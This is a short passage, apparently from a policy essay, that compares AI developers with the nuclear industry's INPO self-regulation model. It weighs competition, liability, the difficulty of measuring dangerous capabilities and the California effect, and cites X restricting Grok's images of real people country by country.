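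AI companies meet some of these conditions. There are only a few frontier developers, an accident at one can damage the reputation of all, and state and European laws could provide sanctions. Embedded evaluators could do some of what INPO's inspectors do, but so far they need the developer's invitation. AI differs from nuclear power mainly in competition and liability. AI developers compete fiercely for customers, no law makes Anthropic help pay for an accident at OpenAI, and no insurer can keep either from releasing a model. Dangerous abilities are also much harder to measure than pounds of arsenic, so a developer that falls behind on safety is harder to identify. The California effect may work for rules about training, since a developer usually trains a single model for all markets. It is weaker for safeguards that a company can turn on country by country, as X did when it restricted Grok's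 images of real people only where they were illegal.
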